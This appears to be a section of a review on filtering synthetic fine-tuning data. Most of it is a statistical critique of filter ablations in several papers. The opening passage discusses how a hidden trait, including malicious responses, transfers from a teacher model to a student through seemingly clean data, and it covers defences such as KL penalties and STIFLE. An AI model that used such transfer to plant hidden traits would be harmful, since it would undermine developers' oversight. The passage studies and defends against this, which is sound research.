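Indirect references to a trait can survive an attempt to delete everything connected with it. Egan and colleagues tried this kind of deletion on several kinds of list, including one where the teacher continued a list of people's first names. The rule accepted only names from a fixed set, which kept out the word "lion", but a lion-loving teacher still wrote "Lionel" and "Leo" unusually often, with frequencies of 7.9% and 6.0%. A keyword search for "lion" would have caught "Lionel" but missed "Leo".

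GPT-4.1 then checked each list for references to the animal, however subtle. It removed every list with either name, along with those that contained "Lilian" or "Alison", and kept only 5,590 of 24,857 lists. This eliminated an obvious source of the trait, but the remaining names still transferred it strongly for all nine animals.

Yanagisawa and colleagues changed the training instead. For the first of three passes through the data, they added a penalty for every departure of the student's next-token probabilities from those of the base model, and then reduced the penalty gradually to zero:

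$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda(t) \, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{student})$$

Here λ(t) is the strength of the penalty at time t, and D_KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. On number lists, the penalty cut the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.0 points to 0.2. This result proves little on its own, since a penalty that prevented all learning would do the same. In a more useful test, the teacher wrote solutions to school maths problems. The penalty cut the rise from 3.32 points to 0.85, while the student's gain in maths was almost unchanged, at 22.2 points instead of 23.0. However, Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points of its gain. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well, and paraphrasing the prompts left the trait in place in many cases.

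This seems to contradict Feng and colleagues' finding that regularisation strengthens transfer, but the two penalties differ. On number lists, Feng and colleagues penalised the size of the weight changes, which still lets the student copy the teacher's choice of numbers if it can do so with small weight changes. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalised the copying itself.

Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limited how far the student model could move along a direction associated with the trait. This reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss on the main task. The method requires the developer to know which trait to look for, but hidden traits are dangerous mainly when nobody knows to look for them.

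Egan and colleagues' own method, STIFLE, removes that requirement. It fine-tunes the base model separately on several datasets from the same teacher and compares the resulting weight changes. The trait should appear to about the same extent in every dataset, while useful skills vary from task to task. STIFLE therefore looks for the direction along which the weight changes have the largest average relative to their variance. If three datasets move the model by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait direction and by 2, 4 and 6 along a skill direction, the averages are 1 and 4, so the average weight change is mostly in the skill direction. Dividing the averages by the variances, 0.02 and 2.67, gives 50 for the trait and 1.5 for the skill.

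In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, subtracting the right amount of this direction removed the animal preference without harming performance on the task. Pushing the model along it by five to eight times the original amount made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which reveals the trait. The method needs several varied datasets from one teacher, and Egan and colleagues tried it only with LoRA at rank 8 and with the same trait prompt for every dataset. They have not tested it on a trait that appears only in certain situations, such as a backdoor.

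## Testing two simple filters on single tasks

Developers of most pipelines run several checks at once and publish only the combined result, so the value of any single rule is unknown. SELF-GUIDE (Zhao et al., July 2024) is the most direct test of simple rules because it switches two of them on and off separately for student models that each learn one task. Its main weakness is that it uses Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model built on Meta's Llama, and newer models make far fewer of the mistakes these rules catch.

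### How the experiment worked

The tasks came from *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), a collection of 1,616 tasks, each with a written definition and examples. For each task, SELF-GUIDE went through four steps:

1. Vicuna read the task's instruction and three demonstrations and wrote new inputs.
2. It answered each new input, again with the demonstrations in its prompt.
3. Code ran a noise filter against greetings and other unwanted strings, and the two-standard-deviation length filter.
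4. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna on the remaining examples and tested it on real ones.

The final test uses seven held-out classification tasks and four held-out generation tasks, which ask for free text. A classification answer counts as correct only if it matches the label exactly, and generated text gets a ROUGE-L score for its overlap with a reference.

Vicuna generates the data it is fine-tuned on, so the data can't contain knowledge that Vicuna lacks. At best, fine-tuning makes it do reliably what it already does some of the time.

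### Each filter helped one kind of task

Zhao and colleagues trained student models on data after applying neither filter, one of them, or both. Their table lists the noise filter as the "ablation filter", a name that is easy to misread.

| Filters | Generation (4 tasks, ROUGE-L) | Classification (7 tasks, accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 55.3 | 44.4 |
| length only | 59.6 | 43.6 |
| noise only | 55.7 | 47.7 |
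| both | 59.4 | 47.7 |

Each filter improved scores on only one task. The length filter added about 4 points on generation, and the noise filter added 3 to 4 points on classification. Using both gives a score within 0.2 points of the best in each column, so a developer who doesn't know which kind of fault the data has can run both with almost no loss in score.

The scoring probably explains part of this split. If a student adds a two-word greeting to a correct 15-word answer, precision is 15/17, recall is 1 and the ROUGE-L score is still 0.94. If it adds the same greeting to a correct one-word label, the answer scores zero. A few greetings in the training data can therefore lower classification scores much more. It is less clear why the length filter missed these greetings, since they make a label several times longer than normal.

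The two filters together account for 23% of the improvement over prompting on both classification and generation. On classification, prompting Vicuna without fine-tuning scored 33.2. Fine-tuning on unfiltered data raised this to 44.4, and the filters added another 3.3 points. On generation, the whole method gained about 18 points over prompting, 4.1 of which came from the filters.

Even these gains are uncertain, because the paper gives no error bars and averages over so few tasks that one can change the result. The 3.3-point rise across seven tasks could come from a single task going from 33% to 56% while the other six stayed the same. The 4.1-point rise on generation could come from one task rising by 16 points. *Super-NaturalInstructions* tests on at most 100 items per task. If Zhao and colleagues did the same, the classification average rests on 700 answers and has a standard error of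 about 1.9 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of up to 2.7 points.

Results also vary between training runs. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that the predictions of small classifiers trained on labels written by language models changed noticeably from one run to the next, and that using a larger model to write the labels did not help. Each filter's benefit in the SELF-GUIDE table appears both with the other filter on and with it off, which is mildly reassuring. It is believable that both filters help, but the sizes of the gains are rough estimates.

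### What the student learned

Before fine-tuning, 45% of the answers were irrelevant, and afterwards none were. That change alone can raise accuracy a lot. For example, if a model gave irrelevant answers to 45% of the questions in a three-label task and learned to guess at random instead, it would get a third of those questions right and gain 15 points. The total gain on classification was 14.5 points.

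Zhao and colleagues tested this idea by replacing the labels in the training data with random ones. A student trained on random labels scored 42.0, compared with 33.2 for prompting and 47.7 for the full method. Training on random labels therefore achieved about 60% of the full method's gain over prompting (8.8 of 14.5 points), even though the labels contained no information about which answer was right.

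Random labels can teach format because the training loss falls when the student moves probability onto the set of labels. Suppose the student gives 45% of its probability to text that isn't a label and splits the rest evenly among three labels, about 18.3% each. Its average loss on random labels is −ln 0.183, or 1.70. If it splits all its probability evenly among the labels, each gets 33.3% and the loss falls to ln 3, or 1.10. Nothing in the data can lower the loss further, so random labels push the student towards guessing in the right format.

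The score of 42.0 is consistent with guessing. Guessing scores 33.3% on a task with three balanced labels and 50% on a task with two, so its average across a mixture of both falls in between. The student trained on random labels may have learned little except to pick one of the allowed answers.

The remaining 5.7 points come from labels that are better than random. This is more than the 3.3 points from the filters, which can't detect wrong labels. The 5.7-point figure underestimates the gain from correct labels, because Vicuna wrote the labels and got many of them wrong.

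The effect of wrong labels is easier to see in a student model that can't make format errors. The small classifiers in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* choose from a fixed list of labels, so their predictions are always in a valid format. They always did worse when trained on model-written labels than on human ones, and the gap widened on harder tasks. On classifying products in an online shop, accuracy was 66.05% with labels from a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 96.26% with human labels.

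Wrong answers did much less damage in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), which used school maths problems. Removing GPT-4's incorrect solutions, or replacing them with correct ones, improved results by less than 2%. GPT-4 gets few such problems wrong, and a wrong solution can still contain several correct steps to learn from, unlike a wrong one-word label.

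### Where fine-tuning failed

On two of the three-label tasks, the fine-tuned student scored about 33.3%, no better than chance. Zhao and colleagues also measured how far the student's mix of answers was from the true mix by adding up the differences in each label's share. This sum, the L1 distance, was 1.33 for both tasks.

These figures are what a student would get by giving the same answer to every question. If the true labels are balanced, each has a share of 1/3. A constant answer gives one label a share of 1 and the others 0, so the distance is

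$$\left|1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right| + \left|0 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right| + \left|0 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right| = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 1.33$$

The constant answer is a fairly safe inference from the published figures. *Super-NaturalInstructions* balances the labels in its test tasks, and 4/3 is the largest distance possible with three balanced labels. A student that gave one label 90% of the time and another 10% would have a distance of 1.13. For the distance to round to 1.33, more than 99% of the answers must have been the same.

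Neither filter could have prevented this, because even if one label dominated the generated data, every example still had a valid label, a normal length and clean text. The student may instead have collapsed while training on reasonably balanced data, and the two published figures aren't enough to tell which happened. Both problems are easy to check for. Counting the labels in the training set shows whether the data is lopsided, and contributors to *Super-NaturalInstructions* had to pass an automatic check for this. Counting the student's answers on fresh inputs shows whether it has collapsed, and doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

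Anyone repeating the experiment should also check what each task is. Zhao and colleagues' table describes task 1612 as sentiment analysis, but the collection lists it under textual entailment, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

Fine-tuning failed in a different way on IMDB, where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. Vicuna's accuracy fell from 90.0% when prompted to 82.2% after fine-tuning. Because the prompted model was already right 90% of the time, at most 10% of its answers could have been in the wrong format, which left little for format training to fix. Fine-tuning Vicuna on reviews that it had invented and labelled itself seems to have added more errors than it removed.

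SELF-GUIDE is meant for people who have only three examples of their task, so they have no good way to tell whether it is like IMDB. Detecting a drop from 90% to 82% takes about 300 labelled test examples for each version of the model (with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of noticing the drop). Someone with 300 labelled reviews might do better to train on them. The share of prompted answers that fall outside the label set is easier to check. If it is already near zero, SELF-GUIDE can't provide its main benefit.

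The invalid-answer rate is usually near zero for current models. The rates that Cook and Song measured for the Gemma 4 family are hundreds of times lower than the 45% that Zhao and colleagues started from. With such a model, much of SELF-GUIDE's gain on classification would probably disappear, and the noise filter's 3-point gain might disappear too.

### Similar tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the four-way comparison on a newer model. The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly train a model on one skill instead of one task, and nearly all combine rules with a model's judgement.

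*GenesisFunc* (2026) covers function calling, where a model answers a request by choosing a software tool and filling in its arguments. The rules check that the tool exists, that every required argument appears exactly once with a value of the right type, and that the turns of the conversation come in a valid order. GPT-4o then scores each conversation, and people correct the ones that fail either check. The student was Qwen3-8B:

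| Training data | Standard tests | Tests with tools from real users |
|---|---|---|
| none (the untrained model) | 88.60 | 77.79 |
| without the checking stage | 92.68 | 83.08 |
| with the checking stage | 93.31 | 83.78 |

Removing the rules, the judge and the human corrections together lowered scores by only 0.6 to 0.7 points, about an eighth of the total gain. The standard deviation between training runs was 0.3 to 0.4 points. With three runs on each side, the gap on the standard tests is about 1.8 standard errors, which chance could easily produce, and the other gap is about 2.9, which is borderline with so few runs. There was also little to filter out, since an earlier step had already picked the best of four versions of every conversation and only about 5% of the samples needed a person's attention.

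*ToolForge* (2025) is the only one of these papers that separates rules from a model judge. It trained the same student to answer questions with search tools, on 4,250 synthetic conversations. The scores are the percentage of answers that match exactly:

| Training data | Natural Questions | PopQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the untrained model) | 20.80 | 24.21 | 41.60 |
| rules only | 3.80 | 5.00 | 5.60 |
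| judge only | 1.80 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| both | 30.25 | 35.20 | 48.00 |

Taken at face value, the results show that training on data that has passed only one check makes the model much worse than no training at all, on all ten benchmarks. The paper attributes this to noisy examples, but it also reports that skipping both checks leaves only 8.3% to 16.2% of the data noisy. Data that has passed one check should be cleaner than that, so noise seems an unlikely explanation for such a large drop in a student model that gains 10 points from the fully checked data. In *GenesisFunc*, removing every check barely affected the same model on a related skill. A fault in the training or scoring seems more likely, such as the student writing its tool calls in a format the test software can't read. The results have no error bars and deserve little weight until someone reproduces them.

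*Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) removed one check at a time from a pipeline that writes tasks for agents operating a computer. Each removal lowered the average score of the student model, Qwen3.5-4B, by 2.6 to 9.3 points. One of the five checks, called Initial Unsatisfaction, presumably requires that the goal is not already met when the agent starts. If the task is to switch on dark mode and dark mode is already on, an agent that does nothing passes the test. Code can run the task's own test on the starting state and discard the task if the test passes. Removing this check lowered the score on tasks like those in the training data from 21.59 to 3.05, while removing the check for consistent judgements lowered it to 3.79.

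If that reading of the name is right, this is better evidence for a simple rule than anything in SELF-GUIDE. The rule targets a specific way an example can teach the wrong lesson, whereas a length limit only removes examples that look odd.

Stricter rules can also hurt. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on recordings of a model carrying out tasks by typing commands. Training on all the synthetic recordings gave a score of 12.4. Keeping only the recordings in which the model finished gave 6.74, and keeping only those in which it succeeded gave 5.06. The paper attributes the loss to discarding more than half of the data, but nobody tested this by training on an equally small random sample. Alternatively, the filter may have removed the hard tasks, since those are the ones a model fails. The kind of task matters here, because training on two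 synthetic sets of similar size, with 124,366 and 139,841 recordings, gave scores of 6.18 and 12.4.

Work on narrower tasks has mostly replaced simple rules with filters that need a model. *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) had GPT-4o write questions about images that targeted the student model's mistakes, and rated each example for quality. Filtering raised the student's score from 72.2 to 73.0 on one set of science questions and from 58.8 to 63.3 on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. Training on only the lowest-rated examples gave 57.5 on OK-VQA, 1.3 points below the unfiltered data, so even those examples were not much worse than average.

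*Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports a similar gain on SST-2, a standard sentiment task. Its method generates synthetic reviews whose effect on training resembles that of real ones. Dropping reviews that belonged to the wrong category, and then those with the highest loss, cut the set from 200 examples to 68 and improved the result by 1.9%. Removing the wrong-category reviews helped by itself, but keeping only the 100 lowest-loss examples did not improve the student. With two labels and 68 examples, a few wrong labels make up a sizeable share of the data, so checking labels should matter more here than checking length.

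*Synthetic Data RL* (2025) does not use the demonstrations that SELF-GUIDE's length filter depends on. It generates training data from a written definition of the task and trains Qwen-2.5-7B by reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the trained model got 91.7% right, and adding 100 human-written demonstrations raised this only to 92.1%. Data from the older Self-Instruct method gave 85.1%.

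## Filtered against unfiltered data in larger pipelines

A filter that rejects half of a dataset makes it cleaner but also halves its size, and both changes affect the student model. Comparing the filtered data with all the generated data shows whether to use the filter. A size-matched comparison, which uses a random sample as large as the filtered set, shows whether the filter picks better examples than chance would.

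The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose each doubling of the dataset adds b points to the student's score, and the filtered examples are worth g points more than the same number of random ones. If the filter keeps a share p of the data, its effect compared with training on everything is

$$\Delta = g - b \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

With g = 1.5 and b = 2, a filter that keeps 90% of the data gains 1.2 points, while one that keeps 50% loses 0.5. Both would do better than the same amount of unfiltered data. Motif Technologies and *OpenMMReasoner* tested length filters without a size-matched control, so either term could explain their losses.

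### Answer filters in OpenThoughts

The most thorough size-matched test comes from OpenThoughts, an open project that builds training data for reasoning models. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, changing one step of the pipeline at a time.

To test answer filters, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, 16 to each question, which comes to 3,950 questions. They applied each filter separately, sampled 31,600 of the answers that passed, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. One control used 31,600 answers picked at random and another used all 63,200. They repeated the experiment with code, maths and science questions. The scores are averages over three maths benchmarks, three programming benchmarks and two science benchmarks:

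| Answers used for training | Code data | Maths data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 63,200 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| random half | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| 8 shortest of each 16 | 42.0 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
| 8 longest of each 16 | 41.0 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| only those with a Python code block | 41.7 | not tested | not tested |
| non-English answers removed | 40.6 | 41.1 | 37.4 |
| majority answer only | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
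| chosen by a small text classifier | 42.3 | 40.7 | 36.8 |
| judged correct by GPT-4o-mini | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| long paragraphs removed | 30.3 | 38.0 | 35.9 |

In the top two rows, doubling the data adds 2.4 points for code, 0.3 for maths and 1.8 for science. A filter that discards half the answers has to raise scores by as much to offset the lost data.

No filter clearly beat random removal. On maths data, all seven filters did worse, and on science data, three did better, by at most 1.0 point. Guha and colleagues concluded that answer filtering wasn't worth the lost examples and left it out of their final dataset of 1.2 million examples. The 7-billion-parameter model they trained on that dataset beat the other open-data models of its size at the time. Earlier versions of OpenThoughts had filtered answers with rules, using answer matching for maths and unit tests for code.

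The results in the code column look more favourable, but the random control may have had an unlucky run. Seven of the eight filters beat random removal, by 0.8 to 2.5 points, and the best matched the full dataset with half the examples, which would halve the training compute. However, the random control scored 39.8, while a model trained in a separate experiment on 31,600 unfiltered answers to the same kind of code questions, again 16 to a question, scored 41.3. The two recipes are nearly the same, and most of the filters' gains disappear when measured against the higher score. The published standard errors are about 0.4 points, so they probably cover the noise in testing a model but not the differences between training runs.

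Of these filters, only the two that sort answers by length and the one that looks for a Python block use ordinary code alone. GPT-4o-mini ran most of the others, including two that a rule could have handled. For the language filter, it judged whether an answer contained only one language, so an answer entirely in Chinese would pass. For the paragraph filter, it had to find paragraphs longer than 750 words, and language models are poor at counting words.

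The paragraph filter also hurt performance by far the most. On maths data, it cut the student's average programming score to 5.7, from 15.2 with all the answers and 14.9 with a random half, but barely changed maths scores. On code data, it lowered all three kinds of score by 5.5 to 11.7 points compared with random removal. The filter may have removed most of the long reasoning that hard programming problems require. Also, if it rejected more than half of the answers, fewer than 31,600 would have been left to sample, and the comparison would no longer be size-matched.

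The results are weaker evidence about filtering for correctness. GPT-4o-mini is a much weaker reasoner than DeepSeek-R1, so its judgments on hard problems were probably often wrong. None of the filters compared answers with known solutions or ran unit tests.

### Question filters and duplicates

Filtering the questions helped more. In these experiments, every training set again had 31,600 examples, but the filter could choose from a much larger pool, so being selective cost no training data:

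| Data | Random questions | Best filter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 39.7 | 43.0 (questions GPT-4o-mini rated hardest) | 3.3 |
| Maths | 35.2 | 41.9 (questions GPT-4.1-mini answered at greatest length) | 6.7 |
| Science | 33.8 | 35.9 (questions GPT-4.1-mini answered at greatest length) | 2.1 |

The paper's text reports gains of 4% for maths and 6% for code, but its detailed results suggest that these two figures are swapped.

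These gains are somewhat inflated because each is the best of 11 to 13 filters. If 13 filters were all useless and results varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would still score about 1.7 points above the true average. The 6.7-point gain for maths is well above that, but the 3.3-point gain for code is not. The experiment on duplicates also appears to include the same code recipe, with hard questions and one answer to each, and there it scored only 39.8.

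No filter was best everywhere. Picking the hardest questions did not help in maths (35.5) or science (33.5). Selecting by response length worked well for maths with two models, but with GPT-4o-mini the student's score fell to 6.8, possibly because the model had got stuck in a loop in many of the longest responses, so the filter selected the questions that caused the loops.

Guha and colleagues also tested two rules for removing repeated questions. The exact rule removes identical copies, and the fuzzy rule removes questions that are too similar by this measure:

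$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the longer question}}$$

The lengths here are in characters. They tried each rule with 1, 4 and 16 answers per question, keeping the total at 31,600 examples:

| Duplicates removed | Code (1 / 4 / 16 answers) | Maths (1 / 4 / 16 answers) | Science (1 / 4 / 16 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39.8 / 41.2 / 41.3 | 38.3 / 37.7 / 36.5 | 35.5 / 35.8 / 35.7 |
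| exact copies | – / 41.3 / 40.6 | 41.7 / 39.2 / 40.1 | 35.0 / 35.8 / 36.2 |
| similar questions | – / 41.2 / 41.2 | 37.4 / 38.8 / 36.0 | 34.2 / 34.9 / 36.1 |

They found no clear trend, and for code and science the differences are small enough to be due to chance. But for maths, removing exact copies helped in all three settings, by 1.5 to 3.6 points. The fuzzy rule removes the same copies and more, so if the gain is real, the extra deletions must have cancelled it. That is plausible for maths, because "Solve 3x = 12" and "Solve 5x = 12" are different problems but share 12 of their 13 characters in order, which gives them a similarity of 92.

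Other choices mattered more than any answer filter. Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B as the teacher added 1.9 points for code and 2.6 for maths, although QwQ-32B itself scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on several of the benchmarks. Using the best source of code questions instead of the worst made a difference of 17.2 points.

### A rule that checks function calls

Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs*, gained much more from a filtering rule. They wanted a model to write programs using software libraries too new to appear in its training data. DeepSeek-V3.1 generated exercises with reference answers from parts of a library's source code, and later generated the reasoning for each. They trained the student model, Qwen3-14B, first on the source code and then on these exercises and two other kinds of synthetic data.

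The model that wrote the exercises didn't know the libraries either, so it sometimes called functions that don't exist or passed the wrong number of arguments. To catch this, the pipeline parses each reference answer and looks up every call in the library's code. A simplified version for Python could be:

```python
import ast

def bad_calls(code, signatures):
    errors = []
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(code)):
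        if isinstance(node, ast.Call):
            name = ast.unparse(node.func)
            count = len(node.args) + len(node.keywords)
            if name not in signatures:
                errors.append(name + ": no such function")
            elif not signatures[name][0] <= count <= signatures[name][1]:
                errors.append(name + ": wrong number of arguments")
    return errors
```

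Here `signatures` lists each function, including Python's own, with the minimum and maximum number of arguments it accepts. If `db.connect` takes one argument, the code rejects `db.connect(path, 3)` and `connect(path)`, which lacks the prefix. It accepts a call with the right number of arguments even if they are in the wrong order.

A later check runs after the model has written its reasoning. It applies the same rules again, and a chat model compares the new answer with the reference. Ou and colleagues removed each check in turn and also removed the exercises altogether. The scores are the percentage of test tasks that the student solved on the first attempt:

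| Library | Both checks | No rule check on exercises | No check after the reasoning | No exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sqlgen | 22.2 | 15.2 | 19.0 | 9.8 |
| reaction | 29.1 | 27.2 | 28.0 | 24.2 |
| Hexi | 47.2 | 44.7 | 46.7 | 30.8 |
| LEANN | 55.2 | 39.1 | 50.2 | 25.5 |

Removing the rule check lowered the score on every library, even though the later check still ran. Each library had 60 to 64 test tasks, and the losses were about one or two tasks for reaction and Hexi, four for sqlgen and ten for LEANN. Only the LEANN loss is clearly larger than chance, but the drop on all four libraries is some evidence that the rule check helps.

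Ou and colleagues do not state how many examples the unfiltered runs used, so the comparison is probably not size-matched. If those runs included the examples the filter would have removed, their training sets were larger. That should have helped, because more exercises improved the student in a separate test. The unfiltered runs did worse anyway, which suggests that the bad examples were the cause.

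Unfiltered exercises were still better than none on all four libraries. For LEANN, the exercises added 29.7 points with the rule check and 13.6 without it, so the unfiltered set gave nearly half the gain despite its errors.

Ou and colleagues attribute the larger losses to larger and more complex libraries, where the model makes more mistakes. The results only partly fit this explanation. Sqlgen is the largest library and has the most dependencies per function, but its loss was less than half that of LEANN, which is about half its size. LEANN also had the smallest training set, with 6,000 examples compared with 20,000 to 35,000 for the others, so each wrong example may have had a larger effect.

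### CuratorKIT and planted errors

The curation library CuratorKIT always runs a rule-based schema check, but its published gains come from two gates that use a model judge. In the hallucination gate, the judge compares an answer's claims with the passage the answer came from. In the reward gate, it scores qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness without seeing the passage. The unfiltered baseline had already passed through a filter for malformed outputs, so the experiment measures the effect of adding judges after rule-based filtering.

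Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, give the full results. Three sizes of Qwen3 wrote questions and answers about contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. The student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, and each training set had about 3,000 examples, except that the hallucination gate alone had 5,000. The comparison is therefore roughly size-matched. These are the ROUGE-L scores on 1,400 test instructions:

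| Training data | 1.7B generator | 4B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| unfiltered | 0.523 | 0.558 | 0.573 |
| hallucination gate | 0.537 | 0.554 | 0.576 |
| reward gate | 0.537 | 0.560 | 0.567 |
| both gates | 0.539 | 0.561 | 0.576 |
| both gates, with rejected examples repaired | 0.538 | 0.560 | 0.559 |

Using both gates raised the score by 3.1% for the smallest generator and 0.5% for the other two. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report in the CuratorKIT paper that no metric got worse. That is true of the combined gates, but three other results in the table are worse than no filtering, and the largest change for the 8B generator is the loss from adding repaired examples. They acknowledge that differences between filtering conditions could be noise. With no filter, using the 8B generator instead of the 1.7B one raised the score by 9.7%.

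About 20% of the examples in this experiment contained planted errors, so it also shows how known errors affect a student. These errors were answers that contradicted their source, answers that relied on the model's memory instead of the source, answers in the wrong style for the subject, and poor questions.

With the smaller of two judges, the gates caught only 17% to 27% of the planted errors in the 1.7B generator's data, depending on the error type. The two gates together rejected 42% of all examples. If those catch rates cover both gates and the four error types were equally common, filtering raised the share of examples with planted errors from 20% to about 27%. In the 8B generator's data, the gates caught 42% of the poor questions and 77% to 89% of the other error types, which would have cut that share to about 9%.

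Filtering helped most where it removed the fewest planted errors. The gain for the 1.7B generator probably came from removing that model's own weak answers. For the 8B generator, filtering removed more than half of the planted errors but raised the student's score by only 0.003.

This result is less reassuring than the ROUGE-L scores suggest. If the correct answer is "The notice period is 30 days" and the student writes "The notice period is 60 days", five of the six words match and ROUGE-L is 0.83. The study's faithfulness measure also compares text similarity, so it may miss a wrong number too. A test that checked facts might have found more harm.

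CuratorKIT does include rules for cleaning source data before generation, and its test of one of them is a warning. The rule looks for passwords and access keys, using known patterns and a measure of randomness called entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the fraction of the string's characters that are character i. The developers ran the rule on 184 examples, made up of three kinds of contaminated text and a clean control batch. It rejected all of them, including the clean ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues present this as proof that the least compute-intensive gate catches contamination first, but a filter that rejects every input would get the same result.

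For ordinary prose, they advise raising the entropy limit for hexadecimal strings from 3.0 to 4.5. That would switch this part of the rule off, because hexadecimal text has at most 22 different characters, counting upper and lower case separately, so its entropy can't exceed log₂ 22, or about 4.46.

### Checking that a question has an answer

In *S3-R1*, Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic questions to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, starting from 10,000 that were hard for an earlier version of that model. Gemini then answered each new question twice, once from the documents used to write it and once from 40 documents that a keyword search returned. Code kept the question if the two answers had a high enough F1 score, which measures how many words they share. For example, "Paris" and "Paris, France"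 score 0.67.

Adding the verified questions to the original training data raised the share of exactly correct answers by 2.8 to 9.7 points on four benchmarks. A model trained on unverified questions did worse than the full method. Goel and colleagues show this in a training curve but give no figures in the text, and they don't say whether the two sets were the same size. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, and half of the reward depended on finding the right documents, so a model could earn reward for good searching even on an unanswerable question. The result may therefore not carry over to supervised fine-tuning.

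As described, the rule can also let unanswerable questions through. The prompt tells the model to write "Answer not found in documents" when it can't find an answer. If the model writes that both times, the two answers match exactly and the question passes. One more line of code would prevent this.

### Why the results disagree

The gain from filtering depends on how often the generator gets the particular task wrong. In the CuratorKIT results, the gain shrank by more than 80% between the 1.7B and 4B generators, as expected if a stronger generator leaves less for a filter to remove. DeepSeek-V3.1 is far stronger than any of the CuratorKIT generators, yet the rule for function calls still added up to 16 points. The four libraries were new to DeepSeek-V3.1, and without access to their code it solved between 0% and 14.5% of the test tasks.

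Training set size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that 3,000 examples were enough to hide differences in quality, and that filtering may matter more with smaller sets. But Ou and colleagues saw their largest effect with 6,000 examples and a 7-point loss on sqlgen with 35,000, while OpenThoughts found almost no effect with 31,600.

The length of the answers probably matters more, since a wrong solution, unlike a wrong one-word label, can still contain sound steps. If the only error in a 5,000-token reasoning trace is in the last 10 tokens, which state the final answer, 99.8% of the tokens the student trains on are sound. This may partly explain why filtering answers for correctness did so little in OpenThoughts. It can't be the whole explanation, because the library exercises also included long reasoning and the errors in them still did harm.

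A better explanation is that wrong examples do the most damage when the data teaches something new, because the student can't learn the right answer from elsewhere. What the student already knows can be thought of, roughly, as extra training examples. On a familiar kind of maths problem, that knowledge might be equivalent to 50 correct examples. If the synthetic data adds 10 more and 4 of them are wrong, 56 of the 60 are still correct. For a function in a library the student has hardly seen, the 10 new examples may be nearly all it has, so only about 6 in 10 are correct.

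The effect of errors also depends on whether the same wrong answer is repeated. Suppose 40% of the answers to one kind of question are wrong. A student that fits the data closely will give the right answer a probability of 60%. If the wrong answers are all different, the right answer is still the most probable one, so a developer who always takes the most probable output won't see any errors. If the developer samples from the student instead, 40% of the answers will be wrong. If one wrong answer becomes more common in the data than the right one, the student will give it a higher probability.

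In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) show that useless data harms a model less than misleading data does during pre-training, when the model learns from web text before any fine-tuning. They compared 670 million tokens of unfiltered text with what remained after each of five filters. A rule against repetition kept 45% of the tokens, a rule requiring common English words kept 50%, and the strictest pipeline kept 2%.

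Models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough passes over the data, performed better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered sets. A model with 15 million parameters performed better when trained on four of the five filtered sets than on the unfiltered text. The filtered sets were smaller, so the larger models may have benefited from the unfiltered text largely because there was more of it.

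The same paper deliberately adds junk text. Documents with shuffled words hurt small models, but the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them than without, except when they outnumbered the original text eight to one. Mohri and colleagues suggest that larger models can tell the two kinds of text apart and still learn which words tend to occur together. Strings of random letters did little harm to large models.

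Unlike garbled text, a wrong answer in fine-tuning data looks like a right one and follows exactly the kind of prompt that users will write, so the student has no way to ignore it. Mohri and colleagues say that false text that resembles good text could be harmful, though they found little of it in web data. A rule that removes garbled strings may therefore do more to save computing time than to improve quality, at least for a large student. A rule that looks up each function name removes misleading examples that the student would otherwise copy.

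## How filtering changes the variety of the data

Few filters remove the same share of every kind of example, so filtering changes the mix of the data as well as its quality. If p_c is the share of class c in the generated data and r_c is the pass rate for that class, its share after filtering is

$$q_c = \frac{p_c r_c}{\sum_k p_k r_k}$$

Suppose a model writes 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and a length cap passes 90% of the positive ones but only 60% of the negative ones, because negative reviews tend to be longer. That leaves 450 positive and 300 negative reviews, so the split changes from 50/50 to 60/40. The overall pass rate of 75% doesn't show this change.

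Applying several filters with the same bias increases the imbalance. Three independent filters with these pass rates would leave about 365 positive and 108 negative reviews, a 77/23 split.

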